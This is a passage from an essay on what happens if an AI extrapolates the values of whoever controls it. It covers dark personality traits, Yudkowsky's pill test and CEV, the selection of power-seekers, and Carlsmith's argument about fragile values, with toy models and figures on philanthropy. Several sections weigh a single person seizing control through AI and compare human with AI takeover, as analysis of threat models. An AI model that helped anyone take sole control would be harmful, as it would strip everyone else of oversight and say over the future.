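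The designer could instead let everyone reflect by their own standards. Ruth's AI would trust her scripture, a Muslim's AI would trust the Qur'an, and Ivan's would trust neither, so each might confirm what its user already believed. Secular standards would produce more agreement, but partly by excluding the sources of evidence that people disagree about, so that agreement wouldn't prove that humans share the same idealized values.

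There is some evidence that believers and unbelievers differ mainly over things that don't affect how they treat others, which would make the dispute matter less. Saroglou (2020), in *Religious moral righteousness over care*, reviewed 45 studies of the moral foundations along with work on values, and concluded that religious people stand out more for their respect for order, loyalty, authority and purity than for their care for others. Many of their disagreements with unbelievers might therefore be about which ways of life are proper rather than whether people should suffer. Even so, a controller who enforced purity across the galaxies could forbid most of what other people would want to do there. And if he assumed that God wants unbelievers punished, their lives would depend on whether his AI let him keep that assumption.

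## Callous, cruel and domineering controllers

A controller who persecutes unbelievers because he thinks God commands it might stop if he learned otherwise, but one who persecutes people because he enjoys it may have no false belief to correct. Gibbard's coherent Caligula is imaginary, but psychologists have measured milder versions of his traits in real people. The danger these traits pose to everyone else depends on whether they would survive reflection and how likely people who have them are to gain control.

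### Dark traits and their common core

Psychologists call several lasting tendencies to treat other people badly "dark traits". Psychopathic people lack empathy and guilt. Narcissistic people feel superior and entitled to special treatment. Machiavellian people are cynical and manipulate others for their own advantage, and sadistic people enjoy hurting them. People can have each trait to a greater or lesser degree. According to *Moral identity in psychopathy* (2010), researchers traditionally studied psychopathy in criminals, but newer work suggests that psychopathic traits vary continuously across the whole population.

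People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, attribute this to a single underlying disposition, the dark factor. They define it as a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. The benefit can be money, status, pleasure or a feeling of superiority. The traits differ partly in how a person regards the harm. A highly psychopathic person may hardly notice it, a Machiavellian person may notice it and not care, and a sadist benefits from the harm itself.

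Moshagen and colleagues used answers from more than 165,000 people to select 70 statements that measure the dark factor. Most had visited a website to find out how dark their own personalities were, so they weren't a random sample. But higher scorers were also more selfish in choices that affected real payments, and more likely to cheat to get out of a boring search task.

### What reflection could correct

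Idealization could correct some of what makes these people harmful. *On the (number of) aversive traits* describes psychopathy as a mixture of meanness (including a lack of empathy and a taste for cruelty) and disinhibition (including poor planning and weak impulse control). Yudkowsky's extrapolation adds self-control as well as knowledge, so an AI idealizing a psychopathic controller would probably remove much of the disinhibition. The controller would stop doing cruel things that he later regretted. But he would also plan better, and if his meanness remained, other people could be worse off than under a ruler whose impulsiveness kept spoiling his plans.

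Reflection could also correct some of the beliefs that people use to justify bad behavior. People high in the dark factor rely on such beliefs to keep a good opinion of themselves, according to *Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality*. Moshagen and colleagues give as examples the beliefs that the world is a competitive jungle and that other people are stupid and so deserve exploitation. Suppose Martin cheats his customers and believes that they would cheat him if they could. An AI could show him that most of them are honest. If his belief caused the cheating, he would stop, but if it was only an excuse, he might look for another.

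Excuses seem easy to replace. Moshagen and colleagues think that people high in the dark factor each hold some belief that seems to them a good enough justification, but not that they all share a particular one. If an AI refuted every false excuse, Martin would have to either give up cheating or admit that he cheats because he likes the money. His need for an excuse is hopeful, because a man who didn't care at all about being good, or about seeming good, wouldn't need one. But the need may be weaker than his wish to cheat, and he might decide on reflection that he never owed anyone an excuse.

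Martin would also be a poor judge of the evidence. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports that people high in the dark factor tend to see truth as a matter of power, trust their intuition about facts, and feel little need for their beliefs to fit the evidence. An AI could work out what he would want if he respected evidence, but, as with Ruth's refusal to hear forbidden arguments, he might not accept the result as his own.

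### Whether psychopathic people know right from wrong

A patient and well-informed teacher might help psychopathic people if they don't understand morality, but more knowledge would change little if they understand it and don't care.

*Psychopaths and blame* describes a task designed for children that tests whether they can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. In a small sample, a researcher named Blair found that psychopaths did not make this distinction reliably. They tended to say that both kinds of act were wrong, whoever permitted them. One explanation is that because psychopaths feel no empathy, they can't see that a victim's suffering is a reason against hitting. On this account, they know that hitting breaks a rule but don't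 distinguish that rule from any other. The explanation is popular but highly controversial.

Larger bodies of evidence suggest the difference in understanding is small. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas like the trolley problem, and others used tests of moral reasoning, which ask people to rank the reasons for and against, say, stealing a drug to save a dying wife. Psychopathy correlated with unusual answers at 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the reasoning tests. With a correlation of 0.16, people two standard deviations above average in psychopathy, roughly the top 2 percent, would on average be only about a third of a standard deviation from the usual answers to the dilemmas.

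The individual studies conflict. In 2010, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. In a 1977 study, psychopaths scored higher on moral reasoning than other participants.

An unusual answer to a dilemma isn't clear evidence of a moral defect either. The unusual answer in these studies is to kill one person to save several, which many philosophers defend. Someone might push the man off the footbridge because they care a lot about saving five lives, or because pushing people doesn't bother them. The preregistered study *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, with 443 participants, used a model that separates these motives. It estimates how sensitive people are to consequences and to moral norms, and how reluctant they are to act at all. Research with this model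 suggests that people with strong psychopathic traits differ from others mainly in following moral norms less.

*Beyond Trolleyology* reports a study that directly addressed the difference between knowing and caring. The researchers gave American online workers dilemmas and asked some whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic people only misunderstood what society thinks, their answers should have been equally unusual in both groups. The results suggested that psychopathic people differ from others both in how they understand society's standards and in their own standards.

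Questionnaires about the moral foundations come closer to measuring what people care about, because respondents say which considerations they find relevant. In a large online sample, people with stronger psychopathic traits cared less about harm and fairness, and another team found the same among offenders. A third team found less concern for all five foundations. Marshall and colleagues, who analyzed these studies separately, call the evidence preliminary and compare differences in the foundations to differences in taste, not deficits. But concerns about harm and fairness do the most to protect other people from a controller, and one who mostly lacks them wouldn't gain them by learning more about other people's standards.

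### The pill test

Under the pill test in Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a psychopath's idealized values could include caring about others, even if he doesn't care now. They do if a fully informed version of him would take a pill that made him care. An AI that carried out those values would then treat other people well.

Yudkowsky added that if someone told him his own ability to care was neurologically damaged, he would take the pill. A reader replied that he would take it only because he already cares. Yudkowsky answered that he had said "damaged", not "missing". He would still value humanity and want to stay close to it, and wouldn't want to be alone with a mind unlike anyone else's. His answer makes the test easier to pass for someone who has some concern for others, or who at least wants to belong, but it gives no reason to expect that someone with neither would take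 the pill.

A small calculation shows why a person with only a little concern might refuse too. Suppose Martin gives his own welfare a weight of 0.9 and everyone else's a weight of 0.1. He already helps a stranger whenever the stranger gains more than nine times what Martin loses. The pill would make the two weights equal, so he would also help when the stranger gained only twice what he lost. By his present weights, each such act is a mistake:

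0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7

The pill would add only acts that Martin now thinks aren't worth doing, so he would need some other motive to want it. He might wish he were kinder, or be lonely, or have learned that employers and friends avoid people like him. The last two motives are common in ordinary life, but a controller of a powerful AI wouldn't need anyone's trust, and could probably have company without deserving it. So Martin might take the pill in ordinary life but refuse it if he controlled such an AI.

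The same reasoning applies to people who are kinder than Martin. Another reader asked Yudkowsky to imagine that he cared more than other people do, and that a pill would make him normal. Most of us would refuse it, just as Martin refuses his. The reader added that anyone who doesn't want to be slightly more callous should ask how likely it is that they already have exactly the right amount of empathy. If nearly everyone prefers their own current level of concern, idealizing each person by their own standards would preserve most of the differences between them.

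In answering Yudkowsky, the commenter whose highest goal was his own happiness found it hard to say why he shouldn't take a pill that would turn him into a sociopath, since by assumption he would be happy afterwards. He decided against it because the resulting person wouldn't be him. Another reader thought a good many people would take such a pill if there were few social consequences, and a third thought many more would if someone described it as protection. These are guesses about other people, but they suggest that some might choose to become sociopaths.

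Yudkowsky's critics also objected that he wrote as if psychopaths and everyone else were two separate kinds of people. If psychopathic traits lie on a continuum, there is no clear point at which people start to refuse the pill. Yudkowsky replied that if humans fall into groups with different moral standards, he would expect the groups to follow sex, age or kinds of neurological damage, not religion. That fits his argument that complex adaptations are universal, but a person can refuse the pill without any damage, just because they have a weaker form of a concern that everyone has.

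A little indirect evidence suggests that people with dark traits may not see them as defects. *Selective Similarity Preference* reports that people with a "darker core" want romantic partners who resemble them in dark traits, though they show no such extra preference for ordinary personality traits. Someone ashamed of being callous would probably look for a kinder partner. But choosing a partner isn't the same as choosing one's own character, and a callous person may want a similar partner because that partner won't judge him.

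### Where dark traits come from and how long they last

Dark traits seem to be fairly stable, which makes it less likely that reflection would outlast them. Moshagen and colleagues report earlier studies in which people's relative positions on the dark factor changed little over four years. People's levels of the dark factor also predicted their particular dark traits four years later, often about as well as their earlier scores on those traits did. Genes play some part, according to Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science*, which also quotes the psychologist Peter Jonason's estimate that people's personalities are largely fixed by about age ten.

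The society someone grows up in may matter too. In 2025, Ingo Zettler and colleagues, including Moshagen and Hilbig, compared the dark factor scores of 1.8 million people in 183 countries with corruption, inequality, poverty and murder rates about twenty years earlier. The University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* reports that scores were higher where these conditions had been worse, both across countries and among 144,000 people in the 50 US states. Zettler suggests that where people break rules without consequences, others learn to think of themselves first.

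The effect was small, according to *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals* (Dolan, 2025). The participants had chosen to take an online personality test, and the researchers didn't know how long each had lived in the country. Countries whose conditions differed twenty years ago may also differ in other ways, including how people use a scale that runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". China, Japan and South Korea scored high even though their conditions were only middling. An earlier comparison of 49 countries, co-written by Jonason and described in Science Focus, found that narcissism was higher where there was more corruption, but that psychopathy and Machiavellianism were unrelated to how healthy a society was.

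Even if a hard childhood made a controller callous, learning this wouldn't by itself give him a reason to change, just as learning that he inherited his temper wouldn't. An AI could instead work out what he would have wanted if he had grown up in Denmark, but then it would be idealizing the values of a hypothetical person instead of his own.

Reflection could help more where hard conditions have changed what people expect from others but not what they care about. The economist Jonathan Schulz told Science Focus that in his research people in the United States and Morocco wanted to cooperate at about the same rates, but Moroccans were less likely to expect fairness from the other person, so they cooperated less in order to protect themselves. If a controller is harsh because he expects others to be unfair, his AI could correct that belief, and once in control he would have much less to fear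 from other people anyway.

### Who would gain sole control

A controller may not be a typical person. In his comparison of human and AI takeovers, Davidson pictures people's values as a bell curve from bad to good, where only people whose values are worse than some threshold would seize power. He thinks the person who ultimately takes power for himself and a small group might be self-obsessed and have dark traits.

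How much this matters depends on two numbers. Suppose that 1 percent of people have severe dark traits, and that they are 20 times as likely as anyone else to gain sole control. Their share of controllers would be

(0.01 × 20) ÷ (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.20 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 17%.

The factor of 20 is only an assumption, but several smaller advantages could produce it. People with severe dark traits might be five times as likely to try, twice as likely to succeed because they lie and threaten more readily, and twice as likely to keep the power rather than share it. They would make up about 5 percent of controllers if their overall advantage were only a factor of 5, and half if it were 100.

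Since dark traits come in degrees, selection would affect more than the worst 1 percent. Suppose darkness follows a bell curve, and each additional standard deviation makes someone four times as likely to gain sole control. Controllers would then follow the same curve, shifted up by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39 standard deviations. About 17 percent of them would come from the darkest 1 percent of people, as before, and the average controller would be darker than 92 percent of the population. Habryka's guess for where Putin ranks on evil is close to that. If each standard deviation made someone only 1.5 times as likely to gain control, the average controller would be at about the 66th percentile, and fewer than 3 percent would come from the darkest 1 percent. So the case for worrying about controllers' traits depends heavily on how strong the selection is.

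Davidson doubts that the line on his graph is in the right place. He thinks that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect cooperation, property, law and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they want for the distant future. A law-abiding person might never try to seize power even if their goals were bad, and someone with excellent goals might break the rules to achieve them. Still, the dark factor gives some reason to expect rule-breaking and bad goals to go together, because people who score high on it are willing to break rules and let others suffer as a result.

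How the controller gained power also matters. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* reports that people high in psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism share a drive for status, but that their assertive, outgoing side may help them most in getting it. That research covered status gained through admiration, but people can also rise through intimidation, which the hostile side of these traits may encourage. A company or an election would probably favor charming narcissists, while a coup might favor people who frighten others. Someone who inherited control, or who happened to run the laboratory that built the AI, would have gone through less selection of either kind.

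After taking power, some of these people might improve. Davidson points out that people with dark traits often behave badly as a means to something else, and that a world leader with very advanced technology and no shortages has less reason to mistreat anyone. Habryka had the same hope for Putin, but it is more plausible for some dark traits than for others. A Machiavellian who manipulates people to get ahead has little left to gain by it. A narcissist may still want admirers, which gives him a motive to keep people alive and perhaps content, but also to punish anyone who doesn't admire him. A psychopathic controller might leave everyone alone if he lost nothing by it, and might let them suffer if helping was any trouble. A sadist's reason for hurting people doesn't depend on scarcity. Davidson thinks sadism and revenge could make a human takeover worse than an AI takeover, since people would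 try not to train such motives into an AI.

Reflection would reduce the danger further if some of these controllers took Yudkowsky's pill, or something like it. If half of the 17 percent did, about 8 percent of controllers would still have severe dark traits after reflection. That figure combines two guesses and leaves out the chance that a controller would never let the AI act on his idealized values.

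### What cruel people could do to a combined volition

Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate everyone's values avoids the selection problem, since a cruel person gets no more say than anyone else. But cruel and callous people could still influence the combined result. Arbital calls one version of this the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90 percent of people would, even after perfectly good reflection, endorse a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. They might value absolute power over their own small worlds so much that they would outweigh the other 10 percent even under a procedure that counted strength of feeling.

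In that case, the usual reasons for including everyone no longer apply. The 10 percent can't appeal simply to fairness, because the majority's plan would be unfair to the artificial people. They don't need the majority's goodwill, since by assumption the majority isn't supporting the project. And they can't defer to the majority as wiser, because they would reject its plan even after reflecting as well as anyone can.

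Yudkowsky's answer adds two steps to the vote by the project's contributors. If the contributors' extrapolated volitions reject the result for everyone, the AI starts again from all living people but leaves out the parts of their extrapolated minds that, given unchecked power, would not care about others' welfare or try to work out what others want. The contributors also vote on this fallback, and if they reject it, the AI shuts down safely. The AI must also delete any worries the extrapolated people have about the check, so that they don't change their wishes to get past it.

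He regards the exclusion as poetic justice. Alice can't demand that others include the part of her that would act against them without their consent, because her own principles would allow them to exclude it. The arrangement should also protect the people it excludes, because those who remain would look after others even if nobody could stop them from doing otherwise. But it needs a line between people who care about others and people who don't, and concern for others comes in degrees. A strict line might exclude most of humanity, and a loose one would admit people like Martin, who would help a stranger only if he gave up almost nothing. The arrangement might also exclude someone like Ruth, if she would enforce what she takes to be God's command without asking what anyone else wanted.

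The people in Thomas Cederborg's objection, who truly want a hell for everyone else, are a different problem, because their power comes from the damage they would do. If a failed negotiation means a randomly chosen dictator, that power depends on two numbers. Let p be the share of people who want the hell, and let h be how many times worse the hell would be than a heaven is good. If the others agree with each other about what a good future is, and the value of a future to them rises in proportion to the part of it they control, the smallest part they would accept is

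(1 − p) − p × h.

Under this rule, a few cruel people can reduce everyone else's share of the future far more than the same number of callous people can. If h were 100, a cruel minority of 1 percent could demand everything. A cruel minority of 0.1 percent could still claim about a tenth, because the others would accept no less than about 90 percent. If a callous dictator would merely ignore everyone else, h is zero, and a callous minority of 1 percent can claim only 1 percent.

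The problem depends on the minority really wanting the hell. If they were only threatening it to get a better deal, the AI could tell, because it works out what people want, and others could refuse to reward the threat. Yudkowsky agreed that a negotiation should not start from a random dictator, and added that anyone who couldn't reliably see this flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to carry out CEV. If a failed negotiation left nobody in charge, the cruel minority would have no leverage.

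The contributors' vote would probably also block such an outcome, since few people would approve a future handed over to the cruelest 1 percent. But the contributors could include cruel people too, and Arbital's procedure weights them by how much they contributed. If 100 people built the AI and they were typical of humanity, the chance that at least one belonged to that 1 percent would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. One such person with an ordinary weight couldn't easily get a hell approved if the other 99 opposed it, unless the contributors' own volition were worked out by the flawed negotiation. But the person with the greatest weight would probably be a founder or funder, who may have gone through some of the same selection as a controller.

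## How much is lost when two people's idealized values differ

Two people's idealized values can differ because of temperament, religion, callousness or chance. If one of them controls the future, how much the other loses depends on the size of the difference and on how quickly a future loses value for that person as it moves away from the one they would have chosen. If value falls slowly, most people could live under almost any controller and lose little. If it falls steeply, even a controller who agreed with them about nearly everything could leave them with almost nothing they care about.

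### Carlsmith's argument

Yudkowsky has long argued that value is fragile, so a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals would produce a worthless future. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why a future shaped by one human's goals wouldn't be just as worthless by another's standards.

The argument for fragility starts with an AI whose goal resembles someone's true values and agrees well with them about ordinary futures. Choosing only among those futures, the AI would pick one that scored well on both. A much more powerful AI would search a far larger range, including very strange futures, and pick whichever scored highest on its own goal. The agreement might break down in that larger range. If it did, a top score on the AI's goal would be no evidence of a good score on the person's values, and the person should expect a future about as good as a random arrangement of matter.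 Writers on AI call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that goals have to be exactly right, because someone would still have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. But the argument isn't limited to machines. Two humans are more alike than a human and an AI, but the argument includes no threshold of similarity above which it stops applying.

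Yudkowsky thinks the future would lose nearly all its value if people stopped minding boredom and repeated one excellent experience forever, or if they lived in experience machines. Carlsmith has friends who endorse such futures. If those friends still endorsed them after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard a future shaped by their values would be about as bad as one that an AI filled with paperclips.

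Carlsmith uses the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. All the lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but then the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, almost every moral theory approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor, partly because people built the theories to fit such familiar cases. In extreme cases, the theories lead to very different conclusions. In Alexander's examples, utilitarians fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious believers spend all their time singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

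Classical and negative utilitarians often think in similar ways and even read the same blogs, but negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering, while classical utilitarians also want as much pleasure as possible. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians would want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content with an empty one. Classical utilitarians might also disagree among themselves about which experience is the best kind of pleasure, one of the many choices that reflection doesn't settle.

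Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, expects the first powerful AIs to have badly organized minds, and expects their goals to depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects an AI's false predictions but not its goals, so nothing would steer this process towards human values. Carlsmith points out that human minds are also badly organized, and that reality doesn't correct our goals either.

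He then takes this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If small differences in values ruin the future, each person can trust only their present self to control it. They can't trust anyone else. They can't even trust their own later self, whose values may have changed after they read a book or fell in love.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than an AI that made paperclips, because they wouldn't kill everyone and would make the future pleasant. He dislikes experience machines but would still give up a lot to get a universe of them instead of paperclips. He also thinks we should be wary of judging people by what they would do with the whole universe. People with different values live together now partly because, with checks and balances, they never find out how the others would behave as dictators. On this view, much of the danger comes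 from giving anyone total control.

### Replies to the argument

Carlsmith mentions an objection by the AI researcher Katja Grace to the claim that human values are fragile. One could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks human, but computer programs that learn to imitate faces almost never leave out the nose. The likely errors are the ones that matter, and differences between people's values may be more like the differences between two ordinary faces. This is a good reply for values that nearly everyone shares, such as disliking boredom. It is weaker for experience machines, since some people want them.

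A commenter on the essay proposed a different way to avoid the loss. Suppose Nora controls the AI, Sam lives with the result, and one of the things Nora wants is for other people to get what they want. The commenter argued that her AI would then consult Sam's values directly, so this part of her goal would stay aligned with his values however many outcomes the AI searched through.

How much this protects Sam depends on how Nora's wishes combine. Suppose she gives her own projects a weight of 0.9 and other people's wishes a weight of 0.1. If doubling the galaxies devoted to either purpose always adds the same amount of value before weighting, she will give other people's wishes 10 percent of the galaxies. If value is instead proportional to the number of galaxies, she will give them none, just as the controller in the earlier example filled every galaxy with art. The commenter thought it plausible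 that a person's concern for others would survive reflection, but only "if you pick the right human".

Another commenter imagined a world where everyone wants tasty food and nobody cares whether others starve. An AI that served only one person's values would be worthless to everyone else, yet they could all agree to build one that feeds everybody. This works because no one in the story can build the AI alone. Someone with those values who controlled the AI alone would need to feed only himself, though feeding the others might take so few of his resources that even slight kindness would lead him to do it.

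Other commenters doubted that anyone would follow a theory to its extremes. One suggested that people use moral theories mainly to justify choices they make for other reasons, so a classical utilitarian offered a galaxy of rats on heroin might change his theory rather than accept it. Another thought that someone who knew their moral ideas came from ordinary life would approach unfamiliar situations slowly and leave a wide margin for error. A cautious controller might therefore fill the universe with a mixture of things that would probably include something for everyone. But people's instincts also come from ordinary life, and they may give little guidance about which new kinds of mind to create.

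One objection was that if people with different values are dangerous, we should regret ordinary population growth, but most of us don't. One reply was that people today share everyday concerns, such as having oxygen to breathe, and generally don't leave one another worse off. Carlsmith, however, asks what people would do if they controlled everything.

### Three ways that value can fall with distance

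Suppose first that Sam judges a future by adding up its features, such as beauty, pleasure and knowledge, each weighted by how much he cares about it. Nora does the same with her own weights. The cosine similarity of the two lists of weights measures how closely their priorities agree. It is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if Sam and Nora care about entirely separate things.

Suppose also that each extra amount of one feature costs more than the last, so that the squares of the amounts can't add up to more than a fixed total. Nora's best future then contains the features in proportion to her weights, and

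Sam's share = cosine of their weights.

With a cosine of 0.9, each would get 90 percent of their best from the other's favorite future.

This result depends on how much the goods compete for resources. The values of the two people who disagreed about art and wilderness had a cosine of 0.92, but the other person's share was only 67 percent because each galaxy could hold only one of the two goods.

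Now suppose that Sam multiplies the features together instead, because he thinks each one is necessary. There are ten of them, and Nora's future achieves 0.9 of his ideal on every one:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Suppose a man's idealized values depend on ten features of the future, and the future Nora would choose scores 90 percent on each. If the scores are multiplied together, he gets only 35 percent of the value of his ideal future, although the scores average 90 percent. With twenty such features, he would get 12 percent. If Nora's future were perfect on nine of the ten features but completely lacked the tenth, he would get nothing.

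Finally, value might have a single peak and fall away on every side. Let d be the distance between Nora's and Sam's idealized values, measured in units of the peak's width, and let

Sam's share = exp(−d²/2).

| Distance between their values | Sam's share of his best future |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 1% |

Small differences hardly matter near the peak, but farther out, each step removes most of the remaining value. The width of the peak matters as much as the distance. If Sam's peak were ten times wider, a distance of 3 would count as 0.3, and his share would be 96 percent instead of 1 percent. So even if someone could measure exactly how far apart two people would be after reflection, they couldn't tell from that distance alone how much either would lose.

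The same reasoning helps show how far Carlsmith's argument applies. Suppose Nora and Sam each rate a million ways of using a galaxy, and their ratings follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.9. If Nora picks her favorite, Sam will typically rate it about 90 percent as far above average as his own favorite. Searching more possibilities doesn't reduce that figure, so extreme optimization is harmless here as long as the correlation also holds among the strangest options.

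But a galaxy's value might instead grow exponentially with its rating, so that each additional standard deviation multiplies the value by about 2.7. Nora's favorite among a million options would then typically give Sam about 61 percent of the value of his own favorite. With 10¹⁰⁰ options, it would give him about 12 percent. Here a wider search does reduce Sam's share, even though the correlation between their ratings is still 0.9. The loss therefore depends heavily on whether the best possible uses of a galaxy are slightly better or many times better than very good ones.

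### How steep people's values are

Yudkowsky writes that losing one dimension of human value could make the future worthless, which is close to the multiplicative picture. He also thinks that if someone made random changes to an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result would fall rapidly, which resembles a narrow peak. Carlsmith's willingness to pay for experience machines suggests a gentler slope, where a future that lacks something important can still be worth a good deal.

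In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most plausible views are steep. They compare the value of the future to a person's wellbeing. Someone with loving friends, plenty of money and satisfying work can still be far from the best life possible because of severe depression or chronic pain. In one toy model, the value of a future is the product of several factors, each chosen at random between 0 and 1. Their figures correspond to five factors. A future that beats three quarters of the others scores only 0.034, about 7 percent of the 0.48 scored by one of the very best.

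MacAskill and Moorhouse also think many people's values would demand a great deal of space. Our descendants could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies, so if twice as many galaxies of flourishing are twice as good, an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what it could. A controller would also have to use the galaxies in almost exactly the right way if the best uses were much better than the rest. They think the best uses probably are much better, and cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said the most intense experience of their lives had been at least twice as intense as the second most intense.

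Such values have consequences that most people would reject. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value by gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best one if you would be equally happy with that future or a coin flip between the best future and human extinction. If Nora's future were worth only 1 percent as much to Sam as his own favorite, he should prefer a 2 percent chance of his favorite and a 98 percent chance of extinction to living in hers for certain, even if hers were a peaceful world of healthy, happy people. Someone who would refuse that gamble, even after thinking it over, doesn't have values as steep as the table's bottom row.

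MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that their conclusion isn't intuitive. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, without war or unnecessary suffering. Many of us would call that nearly as good as a future can be. To agree, a person must think that goodness has an upper limit and that our solar system could come close to it. Someone who thinks so could get most of what they value from nearly any benevolent controller.

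People with such limited wants could still lose heavily if they count suffering separately from happiness. Suppose one flourishing solar system gives them more than half of the most good they recognize, and one solar system of suffering takes away as much. If a controller filled billions of galaxies with happy people but used a single solar system's resources to make others suffer, the total would be less than half of the maximum. For these people, cruelty in even one solar system could matter more than any disagreement about art, pleasure or worship.

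According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, only people who set a low limit on value and add happiness and suffering into one total would be easy to satisfy. They find this view implausible because it can let a tiny change in the balance turn a worthless future into a nearly perfect one. Their argument is about which views are defensible, so it isn't evidence of what most people would want. In a footnote to Forethought's collected edition of the essays, they describe someone who thinks the future is about as good as it can be if their friends and family live well and nothing terrible happens to everyone else. They doubt many of their readers feel this way. They also think most people today probably have no ranking of futures precise enough to put numbers on.

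Reflection might make people harder to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that with the help of very advanced AI, many more people might come to think that every additional galaxy matters as much as the last. Idealizing two people's values could then increase what each would lose if the other were in control, even if it also brought their opinions closer together.

Someone unsure which values they would end up with could average a future's value across the possibilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a person who gives equal credence to three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on one view and 0.8 on the other two, so the average is about 0.53. But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views. They show that other ways of comparing views can reverse a decision, and nobody has found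 a neutral way to choose between these methods.

### People who want the best for themselves

Self-regarding values, which refer to the person who holds them, can set people against each other even if their minds are exactly the same. If Dan and a perfect copy of him each want the best for themselves, each will want the galaxies to go to him. Carlsmith adds that loyalty to a family or community can produce milder versions of this conflict.

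Reflection might make Dan impartial, since he can see that his copy's pain feels just like his own. But like Caligula, he can accept that fact and still care only about himself. Carlsmith calls it a "convenient and substantive" hypothesis that selfish and partial values would disappear on reflection, or would limit themselves.

Selfish people can sometimes benefit everyone without meaning to, as when trade made the world far richer although most traders wanted only to enrich themselves. In their Forethought essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would be enough to produce a nearly perfect future, since selfish people have little reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them. They might even create miserable beings, such as digital servants, for their own benefit. Selfishness is even less likely to benefit everyone if one person controls everything, because that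 person wouldn't need to trade with anyone.

### Whether selfish wants run out

A more hopeful argument is that selfish wants are easy to satisfy. A second house adds less to a person's happiness than the first, and a tenth adds hardly anything. But if Dan cares about strangers at all, helping the millionth stranger may seem as worthwhile to him as helping the first. If so, with enough resources he would spend almost everything on others.

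Economists would write Dan's values as a curve that flattens out plus a straight line. For example:

value = 100 × ln(x) + y,

where x is what he spends on himself and y is what he spends on others. The next unit he spends on himself is worth about 100/x, and the next unit he spends on others is always worth 1. So he spends the first 100 units on himself and all the rest on others. If he has 200 units, he gives away half. If he has a million, he gives away 99.99 percent.

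His copy's loss also shrinks as their wealth grows. Suppose Dan is in control, leaves the copy one unit to live on (which adds nothing to the total, since ln(1) = 0), and spends the rest of his giving on strangers the copy cares about just as much. The copy then gets about 18 percent of the value he would get from being in control if they have 200 units, and more than 99.9 percent if they have a million. Even if Dan cared only a hundredth as much about strangers, he would keep at most 10,000 of the million units for himself.

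The argument fails if any selfish want keeps growing with wealth. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want ever more copies of himself, collect galaxies as a hobby, or want shrines to his own image on every planet. If Dan valued each new shrine even slightly more than helping another stranger, he would build shrines forever, and his copy, who would want shrines to himself instead, would lose nearly everything.

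Someone can also give generously without being impartial. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought most people's extrapolated volitions would be worth no more than paperclips, and gave the example of a British lottery winner who spent his money on drugs and parties. Another pointed out that the man had given his mother, aunt and sister £1 million each. A single newspaper story shows little about anyone's idealized values, but it illustrates how a person can give a lot to only a few people.

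### What billionaires do with their money

Billionaires' giving is a rough test of how much people give away once more money would add little to their own comfort. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' combined wealth at about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 percent, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer, but they give away around $50 billion, or about 6 percent of that. Altrata's newer *Billionaire Census 2026* lists 3,795 billionaires with a combined $15.1 trillion in 2025, which would make the same $50 billion about 7 percent of a 5 percent return.

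The $50 billion figure for billionaires' giving is a rough estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in a footnote that people with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and that billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they assigned billionaires about a quarter of the giving. This assumes that billionaires donate the same proportion of their wealth as the less wealthy people in the group, so the estimate can't show whether people become more generous as they get richer. For that, they rely on other research, which found very little correlation between wealth and the proportion people give to charity.

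Reported donations in the United States suggest a somewhat higher rate. The 50 biggest donors gave $22.4 billion in 2025, according to The Independent's *Top 50 US philanthropists donated $22.4 billion in 2025* (2026). The list seems to omit MacKenzie Scott, since Fortune (2026) noted that no woman appeared on it on her own. Quartz (2026) puts her gifts that year at about $7 billion. Together these gifts equal about 10 percent of what American billionaires would earn in a year from a 5 percent return on their $5.7 trillion in wealth (Fortune, 2025). The total leaves out smaller donors, but it includes a $3.1 billion bequest and gifts to donors' own foundations, which may not spend the money for years.

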